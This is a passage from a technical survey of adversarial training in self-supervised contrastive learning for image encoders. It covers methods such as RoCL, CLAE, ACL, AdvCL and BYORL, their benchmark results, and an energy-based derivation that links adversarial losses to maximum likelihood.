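The gradient of InfoNCE shows what the attack does in the second stage. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the positive, and $p_m$ the probability it gives to negative $m$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the similarity between $v$ and the positive is $-(1-p)/\tau$, and with respect to the similarity between $v$ and negative $m$ it is $p_m/\tau$. The attack therefore pulls the view away from its own partner and towards other pictures, most strongly towards those that already resemble it.

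Suppose that the temperature is 0.5, and that a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive and similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 to two negatives. The model gives the positive a probability of 61%, and the loss is 0.50. If an attack lowers the similarity to the positive to 0.6 and raises the similarity to the first negative to 0.8, the probability falls to 35% and the loss rises to 1.05. The model now matches the view to the first negative, which comes from a different picture. Training on the attacked view teaches the encoder to raise its similarity to the positive and lower its similarity to that negative.

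Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. With five steps per update, as Jiang and colleagues used, an iteration needs about six of these pairs of passes, compared with one in ordinary contrastive learning.

### Which views to attack

In supervised training, the attacker can change only the input, because the label is fixed. The contrastive loss compares several images, and the three methods from 2020 differ in which images they attack.

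RoCL, the method of Kim and colleagues, attacks one view and leaves its partner and the negatives clean. Its full loss uses the attacked view $v^{\mathrm{adv}}$ twice:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NCE}}\big(v;\, \{v', v^{\mathrm{adv}}\}\big) + \lambda\, \ell_{\mathrm{NCE}}\big(v^{\mathrm{adv}};\, v'\big),$$

where both terms also contain the negatives. In the first term, the clean view has two positives, its usual partner and its own attacked copy. The loss adds their exponentials before taking the logarithm, so it can be low when only one of the two is close. The second term compares the attacked copy directly with the partner and so penalises the encoder if the copy has drifted away.

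Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, attacked the other side of the comparison. A classifier scores an input by multiplying its features by one weight vector per class. They pointed out that InfoNCE has the same form if each picture in the batch counts as a class of its own and the features of its second view, divided by $\tau$, serve as the weight vector $w_k$:

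$$\ell_{\mathrm{NCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(w_i^\top f(v_i)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(w_k^\top f(v_i)\big)}, \qquad w_k = f(v'_k)/\tau .$$

CLAE leaves $v_i$ clean and attacks the pictures that produce the weight vectors. Each attacked picture is the positive for one view and a negative for all the others, so changing it affects every term in the batch. A single FGSM step changes all the attacked pictures to raise the total loss, which makes the positives harder to match and the negatives harder to tell apart. CLAE adds this adversarial loss to the ordinary contrastive loss on clean views.

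Jiang and colleagues tried three arrangements under the name Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL). Adversarial-to-Adversarial attacks both views of each picture. Adversarial-to-Standard attacks one view and keeps the other clean. Dual Stream keeps the clean pair, adds an attacked copy of each view, and sums two losses:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NCE}}(v, v') + \alpha\, \ell_{\mathrm{NCE}}(v+\delta,\, v'+\delta'), \qquad \alpha = 1 .$$

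| Method | Attacked | Clean | Attack in training | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | one view | its partner and the negatives | PGD | robustness |
| CLAE | the positives and negatives | the view to match with them | one FGSM step | better clean features |
| ACL, Adversarial-to-Adversarial | both views | none | PGD | robustness |
| ACL, Adversarial-to-Standard | one view | the other view | PGD | robustness |
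| ACL, Dual Stream | a copy of each view | the original pair | PGD | robustness |

### Separate statistics for clean and attacked pictures

CLAE and two of the ACL variants process clean and adversarial images in the same update, which causes a problem with batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the batch mean from each feature and divides by the standard deviation, and it keeps running averages of both for use at test time. Adversarial images can produce quite different feature statistics from clean ones, so shared statistics suit neither.

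A supervised method called AdvProp had already solved this problem by giving the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean pictures and one for attacked pictures, and sharing all other weights. CLAE and ACL both adopted the solution. With a single set of layers, ACL's Dual Stream method reached 40.10% robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning, nine points below a network with no pre-training. With two sets it reached 52.82%, which is higher than the network with no pre-training.

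The contrast was even larger when Jiang and colleagues froze a Dual Stream encoder and trained a linear layer on it with adversarial examples. Robust accuracy was 44.22% when the encoder used its adversarial statistics and 0.28% when it used its clean ones. The convolutional weights were the same in both cases, so Dual Stream had in effect trained two encoders that share most of their weights, only one of them robust. The clean statistics gave better features for ordinary use, with 91.02% clean accuracy after standard linear evaluation, compared with 79.76% for the adversarial statistics.

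### Better clean features

Ho and Vasconcelos used attacks to generate difficult pairs, which help contrastive learning but which random augmentation does not specifically produce. They stated that they did not aim to resist attacks, and their main experiment measures only clean accuracy. With their method, CLAE, the accuracy of a linear classifier on SimCLR features rose from 53.79% to 55.52% on CIFAR-100 and from 40.11% to 41.62% on a small version of ImageNet, but hardly changed on CIFAR-10 (83.27% to 83.32%). Harder pairs also made up for a smaller batch. With 64 images per batch, CLAE reached 54% on CIFAR-100, about the same as ordinary SimCLR with 256.

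Stronger attacks did not help, and PGD gave slightly worse features than a single FGSM step, although PGD is the better choice in supervised training for robustness. This difference makes sense if the attack in contrastive training serves only to find difficult pairs, which need not be the worst possible ones.

Ho and Vasconcelos also fed their attacked pictures to a classifier built on the encoder. Its accuracy fell by only 20%, much less than supervised attacks usually achieve. They attributed the small drop to a difference in the weight vectors, which stay nearly the same from batch to batch in a classifier but depend on the other pictures in the batch in contrastive learning. An attack against one batch may therefore have little effect on the next. The small drop doesn't mean the encoder is robust. When Kim and colleagues attacked a SimCLR network with PGD and the true labels, accuracy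 fell from 91.25% to 0.63%. That attack was both much stronger and better aimed, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each difference contributed to the larger drop.

RoCL gives contrary evidence on how well attacks made without labels fool classifiers. Kim and colleagues made adversarial examples against their encoder's contrastive loss and tested them on a different network that had supervised adversarial training. That network's accuracy fell to 47.25%, compared with 69.83% on examples made from RoCL with labels. But accuracy was still 47.42% after the attack budget was doubled, which should have made a working attack much stronger, so it is unclear what the 47.25% figure measures.

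### Robust features without labels

The main RoCL experiment tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. With a linear layer trained on clean images, RoCL had a robust accuracy of 40.27% and a clean accuracy of 83.71%. Training the linear layer on adversarial examples raised robust accuracy to 47.69%. Supervised adversarial training reached 44.50% and TRADES 48.01%, and Kim and colleagues concluded that a method without labels could match supervised ones. RoCL compared less well on the larger ResNet-50, where it reached 45.33%, against 46.76% for supervised adversarial training and 53.49% for TRADES.

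RoCL's robust accuracy was still 39.74% when the PGD attack was lengthened to 100 steps. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, retested RoCL with a linear layer trained on clean images. They measured a robust accuracy of 39.54% under 20-step PGD, close to the original figure, but only 28.38% under AutoAttack. Running PGD for more steps had not revealed the errors that AutoAttack found, which is the weakness of PGD that Croce and Hein had described.

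The other claim for RoCL is that it resists unfamiliar attacks better than supervised training does. After training against max-norm attacks only, RoCL kept 76.17% accuracy under an attack with a cap on the sum of all the changes, compared with 55.74% for supervised adversarial training. With a cap on the Euclidean length of the change, RoCL was ahead at the larger of two budgets (63.82% compared with 59.26%) and behind at the smaller one (66.39% compared with 72.26%). Kim and colleagues took such results as a sign that consistency between views protects against more kinds of change. They may be right, but the AutoAttack result is a reason to test these accuracies more strongly as well.

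Jiang and colleagues built ACL mainly as a starting point for adversarial fine-tuning, so their main experiment retrains the whole network. They used ResNet-18 and the TRADES loss, and tested on CIFAR-10 with PGD:

| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| ACL, Adversarial-to-Adversarial | 78.68% | 50.12% |
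| ACL, Adversarial-to-Standard | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| ACL, Dual Stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

With a contrastive loss, most of the gain in robust accuracy came from the attack during pre-training. SimCLR alone added 0.6 points and Dual Stream another 2.9, while in the study of rotations and jigsaws nearly all of the gain came from ordinary pre-training. The two studies used different networks and fine-tuning losses, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Jiang and colleagues' argument that features that are stable between views are closer to what robustness requires than the ability to order patches. Of the three variants, attacking both views with no clean pair did worst, and it gave lower clean accuracy than no pre-training. Jiang and colleagues suspected that this variant was too demanding for the encoder.

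Dual Stream pre-training gave a smaller gain on a larger network, raising the robust accuracy of a wide 34-layer ResNet from 55.46% to 56.72%. It also saved time. The smaller network reached 47.38% after one pass of fine-tuning, while training from random weights took 74 more passes to reach that level.

ACL was most useful when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues pre-trained the encoder on all CIFAR-10 training images, fine-tuned it on the few labelled ones, and used the result to pseudo-label the rest. They then ran adversarial training on all the images, starting again from the pre-trained weights. With 10% of the labels, robust accuracy was 51.09%, barely above the 50.43% that the combined method of Uesato and colleagues reached without pre-training. With 1% of the labels, it was 50.67% compared with 30.46%. Most of that gap is explained by the pseudo-labels, which were 86.73% accurate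 with ACL and 37.67% accurate with the older method. Robust training can work with fairly poor pseudo-labels, but an error rate above 60% is apparently too high.

### When robustness survives fine-tuning

Full adversarial fine-tuning undoes much of the saving from pre-training. Fan and colleagues therefore asked when a robust encoder stays robust after someone adds a linear layer and trains only that layer on clean images. They called this property "cross-task robustness transferability" and attributed the difficulty of achieving it to a mismatch between contrastive pre-training, which separates individual images, and classification, which separates classes.

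The first of AdvCL's three changes is to attack the whole image. RoCL and ACL attack augmented views, which can be crops showing only a small part of the original image. Because an attacker alters the whole image at test time, AdvCL perturbs the whole image $x$ and uses $x + \delta$ as a third view alongside two clean augmented views.

The second change is a fourth view, $x_h$, which holds only the high-frequency part of the picture. A Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of waves. Slow waves carry smooth areas and broad shapes, and fast waves carry edges and fine texture. AdvCL removes the waves within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum, which are the slow ones, and turns the remainder back into a picture. Fan and colleagues chose this view because earlier studies had linked high frequencies both to accuracy on new pictures and to the changes that attackers make. The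 contrastive part of the loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_{\mathrm{NCE}}\big(t(x),\, t'(x),\, x+\delta,\, x_h\big),$$

where each of the four views in turn has the other three as its positives.

The third change reintroduces classes, which come from clustering instead of human labels. AdvCL takes an encoder that SimCLR has already trained on ImageNet, computes features for every CIFAR-10 picture, and uses k-means on these features to sort the pictures into $K$ clusters. Each picture's cluster number becomes its pseudo-label. AdvCL then adds supervised adversarial training on these pseudo-labels to the contrastive loss, using $K$ = 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 at once, each with its own linear layer. Pictures of the same class may well fall into the same cluster, so the added loss trains the encoder to resist confusions closer to those a classifier makes.

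In the main experiment, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a linear layer trained on clean pictures, AdvCL had a robust accuracy of 50.45% under 20-step PGD. An encoder from supervised adversarial training, tested in the same way, had 44.40%. Under AutoAttack the two scored 42.57% and 42.22%. The lead of six points under PGD thus almost disappeared under the stronger test, though a label-free encoder that matches a supervised one under this protocol was still a large advance on RoCL. (Chapters of this comparison that put all the methods side by side came with later work.)

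Removing one component at a time showed that, at least under PGD, attacking the whole picture improved robustness most. Robust accuracy was 50.19% with that attack and between 42.12% and 43.51% with the attack on augmented views instead. Adding the high-frequency view then raised robust accuracy by only 0.26 points. Leaving out the pseudo-labels lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points and clean accuracy by 3.1 points. Clusters from an encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 worked as well as those from the ImageNet encoder (with ten clusters, the two gave 50.10% and 50.12%), so the ImageNet encoder gained no clear advantage from having seen a second collection of pictures.

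Results under this protocol are sensitive to details that have little to do with the encoder. For ACL with a linear layer trained on clean images, Fan and colleagues measured 42.87% accuracy under PGD, while Jiang and colleagues had reported 30.31%. Differences in how each group trained the encoder or fitted the linear layer could explain this gap of more than twelve points, which is larger than most of the improvements these papers claim.

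### Few labels and no negatives

SimCLR-style learning works best with large batches, because the batch supplies the negatives, but attacking every picture in a large batch takes a lot of computation. In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) avoided negatives by starting from BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), in which one network learns to predict the features that a second network computes from another view of the same picture.

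Gradient descent trains the first network, called the online network. The second, the target network, has weights $\xi$ that follow the online weights $\theta$ slowly: after each update, $\xi$ becomes $m\xi + (1-m)\theta$, with $m$ starting at 0.996 and rising to 1. The online network also has an extra set of layers, the predictor, which the target network lacks. Writing $\kappa_\theta$ for the full online network and $\gamma_\xi$ for the target network, the robust version, BYORL, solves

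$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \Big[\, 2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\kappa_\theta(v+\delta),\, \gamma_\xi(v')\big) \Big].$$

A 40-step PGD attack makes the attacked view as different as possible from its clean partner. Without negatives, the attack only pushes the view away from its partner, with no other image to push it towards.

A loss without negatives risks collapse, in which every picture gets the same output, as happened in unlabelled training in 2019. BYOL usually avoids this because the target changes slowly. Gowal and colleagues considered passing both the clean and attacked views through the online network and rewarding agreement between the predictions, much as the stability term of TRADES does, but found that this made collapse more likely. They also tried attacking the target network's view, but training became less stable because the batch normalisation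 statistics no longer matched.

The main BYORL experiment varied the number of labels on CIFAR-10. It compared a linear layer trained on the frozen BYORL encoder with adversarial training on pseudo-labels, using the same network for both. The test combined two versions of Auto-PGD, the MultiTargeted attack and Square Attack, and was far stronger than the PGD tests in the other papers of the time. At a max-norm budget of 8/255, BYORL was up to twice as accurate as pseudo-labelling when there were few labels, but a few percentage points worse when most or all of the labels were used.

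Gowal and colleagues emphasised their results for changes with a Euclidean length of at most 128/255. With 500 labelled pictures, 1% of the training set, BYORL reached 65.43% robust accuracy, compared with 69.24% for the best earlier method that used all the labels and no extra pictures. Adding 500,000 web pictures and using a wider network raised this to 75.50%, above the previous record of 72.91%. Using all 50,000 labels as well raised it only to 77.61%. However, the count of 500 labels somewhat understates the labelling behind the web-picture results, because Carmon and colleagues had selected those pictures with the help of labels.

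BYORL also showed that a robust encoder does not need an adversarially trained linear layer. With extra images and all labels, a layer trained on clean images reached a robust accuracy of 77.09%, half a point less than a layer trained on adversarial examples. On an ordinary BYOL encoder, even an adversarially trained layer reached only 0.05%.

BYORL's features transferred more robustly than the pseudo-label network's to CIFAR-100, but not to STL-10. With a linear layer trained on all CIFAR-100 labels, BYORL had 14.82% robust accuracy under a max-norm attack and the pseudo-label network had 7.21%. On STL-10, whose classes are close to those of CIFAR-10, the two were nearly equal, at 37.28% and 37.79%. An encoder trained on ten pseudo-classes may discard information that doesn't help separate those ten, which would hurt it more on CIFAR-100's hundred new classes than on STL-10's familiar ones.

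### Supervised ideas by analogy

All of these methods adapted supervised adversarial training by replacing parts of it. Kim and colleagues described their objective as "essentially the same as the supervised adversarial learning framework", with individual images in place of classes. Jiang and colleagues justified Dual Stream by comparing it to the balance between clean and adversarial losses in classical adversarial training. Ho and Vasconcelos gave the most exact correspondence by rewriting InfoNCE as a classifier's cross-entropy, but that identity does not determine which images to attack. Only later work derived the adversarial contrastive loss from a probabilistic model.

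The groups chose between options by experiment, and the results were hard to predict. Kim and colleagues trained RoCL with four different losses for the attack. The contrastive loss gave a robust accuracy of 40.27%, and the squared distance between features gave 40.12%, even though it does not use negatives. The sum of absolute differences gave 21.05%, and cosine similarity gave 9.30%. Yet BYORL uses cosine similarity for its attack and gets good results.

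## One energy-based model for both kinds of training, 2021–2022

The first groups to use adversarial attacks on contrastive losses adapted their methods from supervised training by analogy. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead derived both adversarial losses from the likelihood of a single probability model of pairs, each made up of a picture and either a label or another view of that picture. The derivation gives a good explanation of why the two losses have the same form but a weaker one of why minimising them works, because it replaces one distribution with another at several points and leaves out a term that pushes in the opposite direction.

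### A classifier as a model of pictures

An energy-based model gives each picture a number, its energy, and treats low-energy pictures as more probable:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{\exp(-E_\theta(x))}{Z(\theta)} .$$

$Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $\exp(-E_\theta(x))$ over all possible pictures, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. There are about $10^{7400}$ possible pictures of the size used in CIFAR-10, so nobody can compute this sum.

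Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, observed that every softmax classifier already contains such a model. If $f_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the network gives to class $y$, they define

$$p_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\exp(f_\theta(x,y))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad p_\theta(x) = \frac{\sum_k \exp(f_\theta(x,k))}{Z(\theta)} .$$

Dividing the first by the second cancels $Z(\theta)$ and leaves the usual class probabilities. The energy-based model also defines $p_\theta(x)$, which depends on the overall level of the scores. Suppose one picture has scores of 1 and 2 for two classes and another has 11 and 12. The classifier gives both the same class probabilities, so ordinary classifier training ignores the difference in level. The energy-based model assigns the second picture a probability $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times higher.

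Their joint energy model (JEM) trains both parts, using $\log p_\theta(x,y) = \log p_\theta(y\,|\,x) + \log p_\theta(x)$. The first term is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed. For the second, write $s_\theta(x) = \log \sum_k \exp(f_\theta(x,k))$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta s_\theta(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat x \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(\hat x)\big],$$

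which raises $s_\theta$ on real pictures and lowers it on pictures drawn from the model. JEM draws these approximately with Langevin dynamics, which starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step towards higher probability and adds fresh noise. Each update of the weights uses 20 such steps.

On CIFAR-10, JEM had a clean accuracy of 92.9%. Without adversarial training, it resisted PGD much better than an ordinary classifier, though at many perturbation sizes it was less robust than adversarially trained networks. The energy-based classifier in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) had also shown some robustness, but its clean accuracy was only 49.6%. JEM's training runs regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them with lower learning rates or more regularisation.

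They also noticed a similarity to adversarial training. Both methods use gradients to alter an input until it strongly affects some output of the network, then update the weights to reduce that effect. Another sign of this connection came in 2019, when Santurkar, Mądry and others generated recognisable pictures from an adversarially trained classifier by starting from noise and changing the pixels to lower the cross-entropy for a chosen class. Ordinary classifiers don't produce realistic pictures this way, and Wang and colleagues set out to explain why adversarially trained ones do.

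### Real pictures in place of generated ones

Liu and Abbeel (2020), in *Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Training via Contrastive Learning*, found a cheaper way to train such a model, and in doing so connected it to contrastive learning. They added to the cross-entropy a term for the probability of a picture given its class:

$$\log p_\theta(x\,|\,y) = f_\theta(x,y) - \log \sum_{\text{all } \tilde x} e^{f_\theta(\tilde x,y)} \;\approx\; f_\theta(x,y) - \log \sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{f_\theta(x_m,y)} .$$

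The approximation replaces the sum over all possible pictures with a sum over $K = 65{,}536$ stored training examples. Unlike the cross-entropy, which compares all the classes for one picture, the new term compares many pictures for one class, much as InfoNCE compares a positive with its negatives.

Liu and Abbeel called the approximation crude and knew of no formal guarantee for it, but it worked well for classification. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.8% to 96.7%, and robustness under PGD was comparable to JEM's, without Langevin sampling. But they generated better pictures when they added back JEM's term for $p_\theta(x)$ and its sampling. They suspected that the contrastive approximation teaches the network to tell categories apart more than to estimate how probable a picture is.

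### One model for labels and views

The contrastive energy-based model (CEM) of Wang and colleagues covers pairs of any two things $u$ and $v$:

$$p_\theta(u,v) = \frac{\exp(f_\theta(u,v))}{Z(\theta)} .$$

The better the two members of a pair match, the more probable the pair is. Let $g_\theta(x)$ be the features of picture $x$. In the supervised version, $v$ is a label and the score is $f_\theta(x,y) = g_\theta(x)^\top w_y$, where $w_y$ is the classifier's weight vector for class $y$. This is JEM in different notation. In the self-supervised version, $v$ is a second view $x^+$ of the same picture, and the score is the dot product of their features, $f_\theta(x,x^+) = g_\theta(x)^\top g_\theta(x^+)$. Scaling the features to a fixed length turns this score into the cosine similarity divided by a temperature, as in SimCLR.

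Ho and Vasconcelos had already pointed out that InfoNCE is a classifier's cross-entropy loss with the features of other views as the weight vectors. Under CEM, both losses also approximate maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the model weights that make the observed data most probable.

### The adversarial loss inside the likelihood

The log-likelihood of a labelled picture is $f_\theta(x,y) - \log Z(\theta)$. Differentiating $\log Z(\theta)$ gives the average gradient of the score over pairs drawn from the model, so the gradient over the data is

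$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\hat x,\hat y)\big] .$$

Here $(\hat x, \hat y)$ is a picture and a label that the model itself generates. Wang and colleagues let an adversarial example take the place of $\hat x$, and the network's own prediction for it the place of $\hat y$. They then add and subtract the score of a mixed pair, the adversarial picture with the true label:

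$$\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x,y) - \nabla_\theta f_\theta(\hat x,y)}_{\text{consistency part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\hat x,y) - \nabla_\theta f_\theta(\hat x,\hat y)}_{\text{contrastive part}} .$$

Averaging the contrastive part over the network's predictions for a fixed $\hat x$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\hat x,y) - \sum_k p_\theta(k\,|\,\hat x)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\hat x,k) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\,|\,\hat x) .$$

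This is the negative gradient of the supervised adversarial training loss, so gradient ascent on the likelihood along the contrastive part is exactly equivalent to gradient descent on the adversarial loss.

The consistency part compares the true label's score on the clean and attacked pictures. Standard adversarial training leaves it out. Wang and colleagues suggest that TRADES, which penalises changes in predictions under attack, deals with this part.

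If $\hat x$ is the clean picture, the consistency part vanishes and the contrastive part becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. On this reading, standard training uses real pictures where maximizing the likelihood requires samples from the model, so the model is never trained on pictures to which it wrongly assigns high probability. Wang and colleagues say this is why ordinary classifiers are neither robust nor able to generate pictures.

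### From labels to views

For pairs of views, the same decomposition has $x^+$ where the label was:

$$\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x,x^+) - \nabla_\theta f_\theta(\hat x,x^+)\big] + \big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\hat x,x^+) - \nabla_\theta f_\theta(\hat x,\hat x^+)\big] .$$

One difficulty is new. Averaging over ten possible labels is easy, but $\hat x^+$ can be any picture. Wang and colleagues use importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution by drawing from another and reweighting. They draw $K$ candidate partners $x_m$ from the data and weight each by how well it matches $\hat x$. The second bracket then becomes

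$$\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\hat x,x^+) - \sum_m \frac{\exp(f_\theta(\hat x,x_m))}{\sum_j \exp(f_\theta(\hat x,x_j))}\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\hat x,x_m) = \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\exp(f_\theta(\hat x,x^+))}{\sum_m \exp(f_\theta(\hat x,x_m))} .$$

This is the gradient of the adversarial InfoNCE loss, again with its sign reversed, if one of the $K$ candidates is the positive. A clean picture in place of $\hat x$ gives ordinary InfoNCE. The model therefore arranges four familiar losses in a grid:

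| Partner of the picture | Clean picture in place of the model sample | Adversarial picture in place of the model sample |
|---|---|---|
| Label | cross-entropy | supervised adversarial training |
| Second view | InfoNCE | adversarial InfoNCE |

The importance weights also give a reason for a known weakness of contrastive learning. The model assigns most of its probability to partners that resemble $\hat x$, but most random negatives don't resemble it and get almost no weight, so much of each batch contributes little.

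The derivation doesn't determine which pictures to attack, a choice on which RoCL, CLAE and ACL had differed. The paper's main text describes the negatives as adversarial, but its appendix draws them from the data. The score is also symmetric in its two pictures, so the argument applies equally to attacking either one.

### A worked example

Suppose that a clean picture of a dog has a score of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and that an attack changes these to 1 and 2. The network now gives "dog" a probability of $e^1/(e^1+e^2) \approx 0.27$ and "cat" 0.73. The adversarial loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$. One step of training raises the dog score with a weight of $1 - 0.27 = 0.73$ and lowers the cat score with the same weight, so it pushes the features of the attacked picture in the direction

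$$0.73\,(w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}}) .$$

Now remove the labels. The attacked picture has a score of 1 with its own second view $x^+$ and 2 with a view $x^-$ of a different picture. At a temperature of 0.2, these scores correspond to cosine similarities of 0.2 and 0.4. The probabilities are again 0.27 and 0.73, and the loss is again 1.31. The push on the features, before any rescaling to a fixed length, is

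$$0.73\,\big(g_\theta(x^+) - g_\theta(x^-)\big) .$$

The arithmetic is identical, but the targets are different. The vectors $w_{\text{dog}}$ and $w_{\text{cat}}$ carry over from batch to batch, while the features of $x^+$ and $x^-$ come from the encoder, so the same update moves them too. If $x^-$ shows another dog, the contrastive update also pushes two dogs apart. One cannot tell from the shared likelihood how much this harms a classifier.

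### The part that adversarial training leaves out

The dog example also shows what happens when training drops the consistency part. These are the weights with which one step raises or lowers each score:

| Score | Full likelihood | Supervised adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture, "dog" | +1 | 0 |
| Attacked picture, "dog" | −0.27 | +0.73 |
| Attacked picture, "cat" | −0.73 | −0.73 |

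Maximum likelihood and adversarial training both lower the attacked picture's "cat" score, but they move its "dog" score, which matters most for robustness, in opposite directions. Maximum likelihood lowers it because the picture counts as a fake, while adversarial training raises it because the picture counts as a dog.

In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) defined the energy of a labelled picture as $E_\theta(x,y) = -f_\theta(x,y)$ and tracked it during 50 passes of adversarial training over CIFAR-10. Attacks raised the energy of the picture with its true label, and each update of the weights lowered it again. Training an energy-based model does the reverse, finding low-energy pictures and then raising their energy. Zhu and colleagues concluded that both methods produce a smooth region of low energy around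 real pictures, but from opposite directions.

The name "consistency" is misleading. An attack usually lowers the dog score, here by 2 compared with the clean picture. The consistency part of the likelihood raises the clean score and lowers the attacked one, so it would widen this gap. TRADES and the penalty that Wang and colleagues later tested both try to close it. The success of these two methods suggests that keeping the scores consistent is useful, but it is not evidence that maximum likelihood requires doing so.

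A further difficulty is that supervised adversarial training can't determine $p_\theta(x)$, the probability the model gives a picture. Adding any function $c(x)$ to all the class scores of a picture leaves its class probabilities unchanged, and therefore also the attack, the adversarial loss and the robust accuracy. But it multiplies $p_\theta(x)$ by $e^{c(x)}$ before normalisation, so $p_\theta(x)$ can become almost anything. If a robust classifier turns out to be a good model of pictures, the architecture or the course of training must be partly responsible. This also fits the measurements of Zhu and colleagues, in which updates consistently lowered the energy of the labelled pair, but the change in the energy of the picture alone hovered around zero.

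Kim and Ye (2022), in *Energy-Based Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, tested whether training the missing term helps when there are no labels. Their model of two views is nearly the same as CEM, but uses squared distance between normalised features instead of similarity. They split its likelihood into the probability of the second view given the first, which gives the usual contrastive loss, and the probability of the first view, which contrastive learning omits. They trained the second term with Langevin samples. After 100 passes over CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on their features was 77.3% accurate, compared with 68.0% for SimCLR. The results were almost the same with 30 negatives per positive as with 254. They did not test robustness, and 100 passes is short for SimCLR, but the experiment suggests that the omitted term carries useful information.

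### PGD compared with Langevin sampling

The derivation needs $\hat x$ to be a sample from the model, and adversarial training gets $\hat x$ from PGD. Wang and colleagues compare the two update rules. Without the projection and the sign function, a PGD step is

$$\hat x \leftarrow \hat x + \alpha \nabla_{\hat x} s_\theta(\hat x) - \alpha \nabla_{\hat x} f_\theta(\hat x,y),$$

while a Langevin step is

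$$\hat x \leftarrow \hat x + \alpha \nabla_{\hat x} s_\theta(\hat x) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\,\varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ standing for random noise. Both contain the gradient of $s_\theta$, which points towards pictures that the model considers more probable. PGD has an extra term that moves away from the true label, starts from a real picture and stays within the budget. Langevin dynamics starts from noise and can go anywhere. The attack on InfoNCE has the same structure, with the similarity to $x^+$ in place of the true label's score. (The first line of the paper's formula for that attack has the wrong sign and would lower the loss, but the second line is right.)

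Wang and colleagues conclude from this that PGD is a biased way of sampling from the model. The extra term can outweigh the shared one. In the dog example, the clean picture has an unnormalised probability of $e^3 + e^1 \approx 22.8$ and the attacked picture has $e^1 + e^2 \approx 10.1$, so the attack has made the picture less than half as probable under the model.

Langevin dynamics is also inexact in practice. It reaches the model's distribution only with shrinking steps and an unlimited number of them, so JEM's 20 steps give a biased sample. But running PGD for longer brings it closer to the worst case within the budget, not to the model's distribution. Wang and colleagues argue that PGD is a competitive substitute because adversarial training is more stable than JEM. That is a good practical reason to prefer adversarial training, but stability doesn't show that the two methods optimise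 the same objective.

### How the attacked picture is paired with its label

The paper's formula averages over real pairs $(x,y)$ and model pairs $(\hat x,\hat y)$ drawn independently of each other. The total gradient is correct under this assumption, but the contrastive part on its own is not adversarial training, because $\hat x$ is unrelated to $y$. The model might generate a ship while the label drawn from the data is "dog", and the update would train the network to classify the ship as a dog. Averaged over many draws, this part would push the network towards giving each of CIFAR-10's ten classes a probability of 10% on every generated picture.

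In real adversarial training, $\hat x$ comes from $x$ and should still show whatever $y$ names. We can repair the derivation by sampling $\hat x$ and $x$ jointly, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are paired. This works only if the attacked pictures, taken over the whole training set, still follow the model's distribution $p_\theta(x)$. They can't follow it exactly, because every attacked picture lies within 8/255 of a training picture, while the model gives some probability to every possible picture, since an exponential is never zero. The contrastive part therefore comes from an approximation to the likelihood, and Wang and colleagues give no bound on the error.

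For the version without labels, Wang and colleagues also assume that natural pictures form a finite set and are all equally likely, so that they can replace the model's partners with ordinary negatives. The attacked picture $\hat x$ usually lies outside that set. One side of the pair can therefore be any picture while the other must be natural, even though the model's definition treats the two sides alike.

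These objections concern the claim that adversarial training is approximate maximum likelihood. The identity between the contrastive part and the adversarial loss holds for any fixed $\hat x$, whether or not it came from the model. The corresponding identity for a fixed set of views also holds whether or not the views came from the model.

### Generating pictures from robust encoders

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues tested whether the theory leads to better ways of generating pictures. They used two measures, both computed with a separate pretrained classifier. The Inception score (IS) is high when the classifier assigns each generated picture to one class with high probability and the pictures cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) measures how far the features of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

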